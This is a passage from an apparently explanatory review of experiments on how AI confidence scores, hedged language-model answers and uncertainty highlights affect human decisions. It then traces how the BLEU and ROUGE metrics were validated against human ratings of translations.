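$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each trial, the person compares $v$ with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both numbers to reduce the error. The person can correct for overconfidence by lowering $b$ and for underconfidence by raising it. To use the reversed scale, the person has to change $w$ from positive to negative.

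On the reversed scale, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% on each of the other scales. In the fitted model, $w$ for that 44% had fallen to about zero, meaning they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to read it backwards.

A warning about miscalibration works less well than this kind of practice. In a second experiment with city photos, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the right answers to ten practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognized the problem, compared with just over a quarter in the first experiment. But accuracy rose by only 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, against 12.5 with the calibrated one.

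The warning seems to have made people trust the overconfident AI too little instead of too much. They adopted its advice 46% of the time, down from 70% without the warning. They also rated its answers as less accurate, although its accuracy hadn't changed. The warning's example may have contributed, because it described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the one they would actually face. Ten practice photos are also too few to learn how accurate the AI is at each confidence score.

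The dot task was also unusually easy to learn from. Participants had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's answers, the confidence scores were very informative, and participants got prompt feedback 50 times. By contrast, a tenant who asks an AI about one lease clause may never find out whether the answer was right.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

In their 2025 experiment, Li and Steyvers varied discrimination. They showed 110 people three-second animations of dots in four colors and asked which color was most common. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer. The right answer then appeared. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five AIs:

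| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Limit from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Confidence that better discriminated between the AI's right and wrong answers raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78% when the AI's accuracy was fixed at 66%. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the more accurate ones, because people could tell from its confidence which answers to reject.

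The last column shows the limit for an ideal user, calculated with Li and Steyvers's formula from each group's accuracy before the advice. All the groups came within about four points of this limit. The first group slightly exceeded it, possibly because this version of the formula doesn't account for people being surer of some answers than others.

These results are the best evidence among these studies that a score computed from the AI alone can predict how well people decide. They come from a task with constant feedback and only 21 to 23 people per group. Calibration probably varied too, because an AI with better discrimination has to give more extreme scores to be calibrated. But people had 100 trials to learn what the scores meant.

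In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a 2026 experiment that varied discrimination, although they describe it as a test of calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on ten puzzles and labeled its confidence high, medium or low.

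The researchers called eight puzzles calibrated because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called seven others miscalibrated because it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Its confidence was medium on the rest. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

Giving high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones is perfect discrimination, not calibration. Fregosi and colleagues themselves equate their miscalibrated scores with what psychologists call poor metacognitive sensitivity.

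The experiment also did not compare people who had a good AI with people who had a bad one. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles in the same order. The AI's high or low confidence label matched whether its answer was correct on eight puzzles and was misleading on seven. Anyone who followed the AI when its confidence was high and ignored it when its confidence was low would tend to do better on the eight than on the seven. The 18-point difference therefore mostly measures how strongly people respond to confidence, although differences between the puzzles could also have contributed.

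People did respond strongly. The published odds can be converted into percentages:

| First answer and advice | Wrong in the end, high AI confidence | Wrong in the end, low AI confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person wrong, AI right | 35% | 86% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 32% | 12% |

With low confidence, the AI's right answers seldom corrected a mistake. With high confidence, its wrong answers often spoiled a correct answer.

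### Changing how the AI's confidence fits the person's

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) used a card game to test human alignment, meaning that a "yes" outcome never becomes less likely as either the person's or the AI's confidence rises. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile, and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess.

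Each AI score appeared with two piles, one containing more red cards than the score implied and the other containing fewer by the same amount. These differences cancelled out, so the AI was perfectly calibrated by design.

The researchers varied alignment across three groups of about 100 people by changing which cards the players saw. For the least aligned group, they biased the draw toward black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's score indicated, and toward red cards when it was less red. At the same AI score, players could then feel surer of red when red was less likely. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, 0.10 in a group with the opposite bias, and 0.06 in a group with unbiased draws.

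The outcome was how often a player's final guess was the best one for the pile, regardless of the color of the card drawn. Players whose first guess wasn't the best corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. The AI's scores had the same calibration and discrimination in all three groups, so no metric computed from the AI alone could have predicted this difference.

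Alignment may not explain all of the 15 points, though. The groups saw different selections of cards, so their bad first guesses came in different kinds of rounds. Comparing only the rounds with bad first guesses doesn't fully remove this difference.

A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's. For this group, the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for different levels of the player's confidence, using data from 302 other people. This cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players then made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not their first guess had been the best one. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak when it hadn't. The measured benefit of realigning an AI's confidence is small so far, though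 a closer match might help more.

### What people learn for later

The blood-cell experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, measured how people judged cells later, without the classifier, so it doesn't contradict the finding that miscalibration hurts decisions about city photos. Even during practice, people gave their own probability for each cell before they saw the classifier's, and they didn't revise it.

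Recalibration cut the classifier's calibration term from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing the order of its scores, yet people learned more from the original classifier because it gave them an example of more moderate judgements than their own. At the start, they were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their judgements were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. The recalibrated classifier was at least as extreme as they were. It gave probabilities in those outer ranges for over 80% of the cells, which was justified because it was much more accurate than they were.

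People who saw the original version became less certain overall, but they didn't become better than the other groups at recognizing which cells were hard. The same display might therefore make beginners who were already too cautious even more so. A novice who can still consult a classifier that is right 94% of the time should usually follow it. The more certain version might have been better for encouraging that, as it was in the experiments with exaggerated confidence.

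### Why displaying confidence has little effect on average

These experiments may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect of displaying the AI's confidence. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Overconfident scores can help people who underuse an accurate AI but hurt people who already do better than the AI. An informative score may also do little for people who can't interpret it.

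Feedback accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. People in the city-photo experiment got no feedback and followed the scores as given, and a ten-point shift in the scores lowered their accuracy by about five points. In the dot experiment, where people did get feedback, they overcame a larger distortion within 50 trials. Feedback can't make up for scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so discrimination still mattered after 100 trials in the experiment with five AIs.

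Calibration should therefore matter more for someone who asks a single question than for someone who uses the same system every day and sees the results. None of these experiments varied calibration, discrimination and feedback independently in the same task, so none tested this directly.

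## Experiments with answers written by language models

Most of the experiments described so far showed people a short answer with a number beside it, but chatbots usually answer with a paragraph and no number. UC Irvine (2025), announcing research by its own staff, noted that models such as ChatGPT didn't automatically include a confidence level in their answers. Readers have to judge an answer from features of the text such as hedging, length and how convincing the explanation sounds.

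According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

An evaluator can ask readers how likely they think an answer is to be right and compute the ECE and AUROC of their estimates, instead of scoring token probabilities, which these readers never see.

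### What readers infer from a paragraph

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people. Each person read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own token-based confidence, which the readers didn't see. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

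| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received little of it. Readers' confidence also had a much higher ECE than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because readers trusted the answers too much. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and people used to better answers would have overestimated them.

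For the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence, and to write it at one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. A different group of 179 people read the explanations. Their confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although readers of the long versions were no better at recognizing wrong answers (AUROC 0.54) than readers of the shortest ones (0.57).

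Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In these cases, readers' ECE was much closer to the model's, and their AUROC improved. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously, so the simulation could understate the benefit.

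On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model, and 45% with PaLM 2, compared with 47%. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both scores for their confidence but did not make their answers more accurate.

The accept-or-decide model predicts this. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better answer or can find one. Untrained people in earlier research got about 35% of similar questions right, so most of these readers should have accepted any answer with more than about a 35% chance of being right. That covers nearly every answer, including many to which the language model assigned low confidence. When people overrode the language model, they were right 33% of the time, while its answers to those questions were right 39%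 of the time.

### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages to write such text.

First, they had the model write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one summary and gave each claim a confidence based on how many paragraphs contained it. They then trained Llama on the summaries, so that it learned to write a summary with confidences in a single attempt.

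Second, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question that the model hadn't seen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. A vague paragraph gets a low reward because it leaves the reader unsure, and a confident mistake gets a large penalty.

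Band and colleagues then tested the linguistically calibrated text on people, comparing it with text from a version of Llama trained in a similar way but rewarded only for being correct. Readers' forecasts had a significantly lower ECE with the calibrated text, and were about as accurate or more accurate. Forecasts from simulated readers closely matched those from people.

The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This isolates the effect of the text, but the experiment can't show how much the text adds to a person's own knowledge. The readers also made no decisions with anything at stake. The link to decisions comes from a theorem that calibrated forecasts let people correctly estimate how well a choice will turn out.

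The comparison with GPT-4 also shows that reader ECE is a limited measure of usefulness. With simulated readers, the trained Llama had an ECE comparable to GPT-4's, but GPT-4's text was far more factual. Someone who chose between the two models by ECE alone could end up with many more wrong answers.

### Adding a percentage

The other approach is to show readers a numerical confidence score. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, recruited 181 people to take a 60-question multiple-choice exam, with about 20 people in each version of the experiment. The main versions used answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, another small open model. Some people saw a confidence score obtained by prompting the model, some saw one from a model fine-tuned on thousands of marked answers, and some saw a random number between 0% and 100%.

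People agreed with the model more often when the fine-tuned score was high and less often when it was low. They mostly ignored the random numbers. The prompted scores clustered together, so people had little to respond to. Average accuracy was still about the same in all these groups, and confidence scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised the average.

The participants' comments resemble the thresholds in the accept-or-decide model. One became very skeptical when the language model's confidence was below 50%. Another almost always accepted answers above 45% and thought harder about the rest. A third followed the language model regardless of its confidence when they had no idea of the answer themselves.

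Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary and give several reasons for caution. People learned the right answer after each question, so they could discover how reliable the model was without a confidence score. The questions were hard for non-experts, and the biggest difference in accuracy was between having a model's help and having none. People may also find percentages difficult to use. Even a clear gain in accuracy would not have shown whether calibration or discrimination was responsible, because fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC in the researchers' tests of the method.

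Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) also found no gain in accuracy. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group of 48 saw only the answers. A second group also saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. A fourth saw each word shaded according to its token probability. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

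| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Percentage for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Shading the words made people agree with the model more, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The table doesn't show that people who saw the diagram followed links about 43% less often, and searched the web about 28% less often, than people who were shown no uncertainty. They seem to have checked the uncertainty in the diagram instead of checking the facts.

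The researchers did not choose the answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they suggest that overconfidence may explain the lack of benefit. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it, because the displays differed in where the number came from, how much of the text it covered and how it looked. The researchers also selected the answers so that half were wrong, so a model that was well calibrated on ordinary medical questions would probably have looked overconfident on these eight.

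### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting can help if it marks the right tokens. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They compared code with no highlights, with highlights on the least probable tokens, and with highlights on the tokens a programmer would be most likely to change.

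Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over showing the plain code. Highlighting likely edits made programmers faster, and they concentrated their changes on the highlighted parts. The researchers illustrate the difference with a function that contained a 1 where it needed a −1. The edit-based method highlighted the 1, while the method based on token probability highlighted the function's name, which was improbable only because many other names would have done equally well. Even perfectly calibrated token probabilities would have this fault, because they measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely it is to be a mistake.

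The edit predictions were unusually good, though, because the researchers had already given the same code to nine other programmers, six per task, and used the share who changed a token as its probability of needing an edit. The experiment therefore shows what programmers could do with very good predictions. A tool for new code would have to predict edits that nobody had yet made, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest it could learn to do so from records of how programmers use such tools.

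### After a confident mistake

A single answer can also change how people treat the next one. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). They simulated the model and used fictional questions, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each of 60 questions, people saw an answer and its confidence, said whether they thought the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they were correct.

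Of the ordinary answers, 70% were right. The right ones had confidence scores from 45% to 85%, and the wrong ones from 20% to 55%. Some people saw only ordinary answers. Others saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of at least 70%, and then 45 more ordinary ones. The five confident mistakes reduced average bets from 7 cents to 5. After them, people earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for people who saw only ordinary answers. Five right answers with confidence below 40% reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

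The ordinary answers weren't calibrated in the usual sense, although Dhuliawala and colleagues describe them that way. Every ordinary answer with confidence above 55% was right and every one below 45% was wrong, which implies an ECE of about 0.27. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only these answers judged 92% of them correctly, while the best fixed rule for using the scores would be expected to get 91%. As in the dot experiment, people who got feedback could learn to use a badly calibrated scale.

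The follow-up varied the number of confident mistakes from none to nine. The researchers' recipe for generating the answers makes it possible to work out the scores each group's 60 answers would be expected to have, and to compare them with what people won once the mistakes were over:

| Confident mistakes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Later winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 207 cents |
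| 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 188 cents |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 193 cents |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 158 cents |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 147 cents |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 118 cents |

ECE hardly changed, although winnings fell by more than 40%. The ordinary high-confidence answers were always right, so their confidence scores were too low, and adding a few wrong answers at the same confidence levels brought accuracy closer to the stated confidence. The Brier score and AUROC both got steadily worse as winnings fell. However, the groups differed only in how many mistakes the researchers added, and accuracy also fell from 70% to 60%, so counting errors would have predicted the winnings just as well.

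The confident mistakes had a lasting effect mainly on how much people were willing to bet. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident mistakes correctly judged 90% of the answers, almost as many as people who had seen none. But they bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. An experiment that measured only the accuracy of final decisions would have missed most of this effect.

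### Combining people's answers with a model's

Some researchers have used the model's confidence in a formula instead of showing it to people. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined the judgements of 171 neuroscience experts with those of three Llama 2 models. The task was to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. The experts made 503 judgements and rated their confidence in each. Each model's answer was the version to which it assigned the higher probability, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

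The researchers then combined the choices as votes in a logistic regression, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence and by a coefficient learned from other cases. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and kept only the votes, adding an expert no longer reliably improved the teams. In a second task, with noisy photographs, removing the ratings made no difference to teams that included a person.

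Yáñez and colleagues say that this kind of teamwork requires well-calibrated confidence, by which they mean that accuracy rises with confidence. That property is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Their regression doesn't require confidence scores to match accuracy, because it can give a smaller coefficient to a voter who is always overconfident.

The gains from adding people were much smaller with a newer model. Xu and colleagues found that their best combination of people and GPT-5-mini beat the model alone by only 0.4 points. They used the Brier score to choose between two confidence signals, the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its 20 sampled answers. They picked recalibrated stated confidence, which had a Brier score of 0.174, and used only that signal to decide which questions to give to people. They therefore didn't test whether agreement, which had a worse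 Brier score, would have led to worse results. The experiment also had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the people it worked with, who weren't experts. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately used weaker models and the test cases where the models' lead was smaller, because people can add little when a model is much more accurate than they are.

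Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model alone. It rose 17 points where the model's own answer was right and 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The model's uncertainty correctly identified hard questions, but the explanations did little to help people spot its mistakes.

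### How many signals each study compared

To find out whether a calibration score predicts performance, researchers need both measurements for a range of confidence signals. These studies rarely have both, and none has many real signals:

| Study | Signals compared | Calibration score | Compared with performance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Default and matched wording | ECE of readers' confidence | Yes; ECE improved, accuracy didn't |
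| Band and colleagues | Text from several versions of a model | ECE of readers' forecasts | Only with the accuracy of the same forecasts |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Three percentages, one of them random | ECE of the methods in separate tests | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Three displays | None | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Two kinds of highlight | None | No |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | One simulated signal with added errors | ECE, similar for all groups | No |
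| Yáñez and colleagues | Votes with and without confidence | None | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Two, but only one used with people | Brier score | No |

Two or three signals are too few to establish a correlation, because a score unrelated to performance would still rank two signals correctly half the time and three signals one time in six.

The tasks are also narrow. Apart from the programming experiment, most of these studies used questions with one known answer, but Devic and colleagues cite a collection of real chatbot conversations in which only 6.3% of requests were factual questions. The models are also old or small. Even the two studies from 2026 used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, so there would be fewer for people to catch by looking at its confidence.

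## How BLEU and ROUGE were tested against people

Machine translation researchers regularly collect human ratings of competing systems and check whether automatic scores agree with those ratings. They have done this far more often than anyone has tested calibration scores against people, and Devic and colleagues cite their work as a precedent. The work has gone on for more than twenty years, and several of its early conclusions didn't last.

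### What the two scores compute

BLEU measures how much a machine translation overlaps with reference translations written by people. A program lists every word, pair, triple and run of four words in the machine's output, and finds the share of each kind that also appears in a reference, adding up the counts over the whole test set before dividing. The score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

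where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four shares and BP is a penalty for short output. If the output has $c$ words and the references have $r$, BP is 1 when $c$ is larger than $r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, so an output that is 10% too short loses about a tenth of its score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but researchers often multiply it by 100 and talk about BLEU points.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculate the BLEU score of a machine-translated sentence about a prisoner's flight to Miami. The translation has 18 words and punctuation marks, 15 of which appear in at least one of four reference translations. So do 10 of its 17 consecutive pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 runs of four. One reference is the same length, so there is no length penalty and the BLEU score is 0.42. A reader would notice that the translation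 ends "the American plane, which will to Miami, Florida", with a verb missing.

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. Unlike BLEU, its basic version starts from the reference and measures what share of the reference's words or word sequences also appear in the machine's summary. If the reference contains 100 word pairs and the machine's summary includes 20 of them, ROUGE-2 is 0.20. Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Starting from the reference suits summaries because the main concern is that the machine has left out something important. This approach also favors long summaries, which have more chances to match, so fair comparisons need a length limit.

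### The first test of BLEU

Papineni and colleagues, who proposed BLEU in 2002, tested it on Chinese news translated into English by three machine systems and two human translators. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated 250 of the translations on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU's scores for the five systems and translators had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' average ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'.

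These near-perfect correlations each rest on only five points, two of which are human translators. The machine systems of 2002 were much worse than human translators, so any score that separated the two groups would have correlated strongly with the ratings. The test gave much weaker evidence that BLEU could rank two machine systems of similar quality, which is what most researchers went on to use it for.

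### Systems that BLEU underrated

By 2006, papers routinely cited a higher BLEU score as evidence of better translation, and developers were automatically tuning their systems to maximize it. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to distrust this practice. BLEU accounts for word order only within sequences of words that match a reference translation. The sentence can therefore be cut between any two neighboring words that don't match a reference as a pair, and the pieces can be rearranged without lowering the score. The Miami sentence has eight such pieces, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken" and has the same BLEU score as the original.

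No real system would produce that sentence, so the argument shows only that BLEU could fail. The practical evidence came from an evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation that NIST, the US standards agency, ran in 2005. Judges ranked one of the seven entries first, but it came sixth by BLEU score. Across all seven entries, BLEU scores accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' scores for adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning the translation kept). Without that entry, they accounted for 87%. For fluency, removing the entry raised the figure from 0.2% to 74%.

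The misranked entry was only partly automatic. English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase, without using the Arabic text, and then edited the result. Their English was good but differed from the references, such as "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott". The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and most had been tuned on BLEU. BLEU ranked those six well against one another but was unreliable for entries built differently.

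One partly human entry could be a special case, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran their own test. They compared Systran, which translated using hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one of these on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 translated French sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than would be expected from its BLEU score.

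Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system, comparing similar systems and tuning. But they pointed out that some researchers had dropped promising ideas because BLEU scores didn't improve, and that a few of those ideas may have made translations better in ways BLEU couldn't detect.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on sentences

Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers found in a 2017 search. Reiter treated BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, which researchers measure because it is quicker than waiting to see whether the patient lives longer. Following a medical standard, Reiter classed correlations of at least 0.85 as high, from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and below 0.70 as low.

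BLEU had mostly medium or high correlations with human ratings only for whole translation systems, where each data point is one system's BLEU score and its average human rating. Correlations were poor when each data point was a single text. For programs that generate text from data, they were poor for both whole systems and single texts.

The difference between systems and texts is largely a matter of averaging. Suppose the true quality of single sentences has a standard deviation of 10 points, and an automatic score equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. Across single sentences, the correlation between the score and quality is

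$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}} \approx 0.45$$

Over 1,000 sentences, the random error in a system's average shrinks to $20/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.63. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation across systems is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.63^2}} \approx 0.95$$

The same score is then excellent for telling which system is better, even though it is a poor guide to whether any particular sentence is right. But averaging removes only errors that vary from sentence to sentence. If a metric scores nearly everything a system produces too low, as BLEU did with Systran, the average stays too low however many sentences are included.

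Even for whole systems, the correlations were unstable. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic scores with human ratings every year, and Reiter lists its results for news translated between the same two languages:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
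| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Reiter concludes that BLEU's validity depends on the details of each comparison, which makes it hard to know whether it will work in a new one. Chance may account for much of the spread in correlations, since with 12 systems a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) suggests a more specific reason for the low figures of the early years, which is that strong rule-based systems like Systran were still competing then and their BLEU scores were too low. By 2016 few such systems remained, and statistical ones mostly outperformed them. BLEU's formula had hardly changed since 2002, so its record improved because the systems it scored had changed.

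### How two systems can make a correlation

At WMT in 2019, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems. Mathur and colleagues found that the correlation fell to 0.81 when they removed two systems that were far worse than the rest.

For example, four systems might have BLEU scores of 30, 30, 32 and 32, and human ratings of 70, 72, 70 and 72, in that order. The correlation is 0, so BLEU doesn't help predict which of the four people prefer. Adding a very bad system with a BLEU score of 21 and a rating of 61 raises the correlation to 0.95, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the original four.

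Something very close to this happened with YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source text and uses no reference. Here are three of the cases that Mathur and colleagues report:

| Metric and languages | All systems | Without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

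In the Gujarati case, removing the outlier revealed a strong correlation, as removing the human-aided entry did in 2005. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the correlation both with and without outliers. They identify outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system that is unusual only in how its metric score relates to its human rating may be the most informative one in the data. They count a system as an outlier if its rating is more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. Extreme values barely affect this version of the standard deviation.

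Mathur and colleagues also examined a result from that year's WMT that seemed to show automatic scores failing for good systems. For some languages, the scores' correlation with human judgments fell to zero or below when only the four best systems were included. Correlations over four similar systems are mostly noise, however. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 for the top four systems but agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, so replacing one system completely reversed the result. They concluded that there was too little data to tell whether scores were worse for good systems or only for systems close together in quality.

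A researcher comparing a new system with an old one needs to know whether a higher score means a better system, not how strongly scores correlate with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues checked this on 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was statistically significant but less than three points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of those pairs. Even at three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points. When BLEU showed no significant difference, raters still preferred one system in half of such pairs.

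The first result may slightly underrate BLEU, since raters can miss a small but real difference. The second doesn't have this problem. Newer metrics made fewer mistakes than BLEU, but more than half of the mistakes made by any of the five metrics tested were made by all five. Agreement between several automatic scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Better metrics, then a surprise

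Many newer metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", ranked 20 metrics on 201 comparisons that covered three language pairs, four kinds of text, and both systems and single segments (usually sentences). BLEU came 19th. Neural metrics took the top places and did well on all four kinds of text, including those unlike the news they had mostly been trained on.

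Freitag and colleagues also replaced WMT's usual human ratings, which came largely from people who weren't professional translators and who gave each translation a single number. These ratings had become so unreliable for good translations that they ranked human translators below machines, and some metrics were arguably more accurate than the ratings meant to test them. For the new ratings, professional translators and trained raters marked each error and its severity, with a major error usually counting five times as much as a minor one. Mathur and colleagues used the older kind of rating, so some of the mistakes they attribute to metrics may have been the raters'.

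The ranking changed again three years later. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report these averages for 14 language pairs:

| Method | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, asked to rate translations | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF (overlap of letters) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
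| COMET-22 (neural) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A model that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The system figures measure how closely each metric matches people's judgments about which of two systems is better, including how certain those judgments are. The segment figures measure how often each metric orders two translations of the same text as people do, counting ties. COMET-22 was among the best metrics in 2022, but in this test a released version of it did worse than BLEU on systems and no better on segments.

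Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the old metrics surprising and don't claim to have explained it. The test texts were longer and deliberately harder than before, and there were more languages. But one of their analyses, on translation systems that optimize metrics, suggests another cause. On a selected set of systems, COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77. This would be expected if some developers had optimized their systems for COMET and similar metrics, as developers did for BLEU twenty years earlier, and had improved their scores more than their quality.

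GPT-4.1's results are another reason to consider system rankings and segment rankings separately. GPT-4.1 was the best method for deciding which system was better, but BLEU was better than GPT-4.1 at ranking translations of the same text. A developer choosing a system would therefore want a different tool from a reader checking one paragraph.

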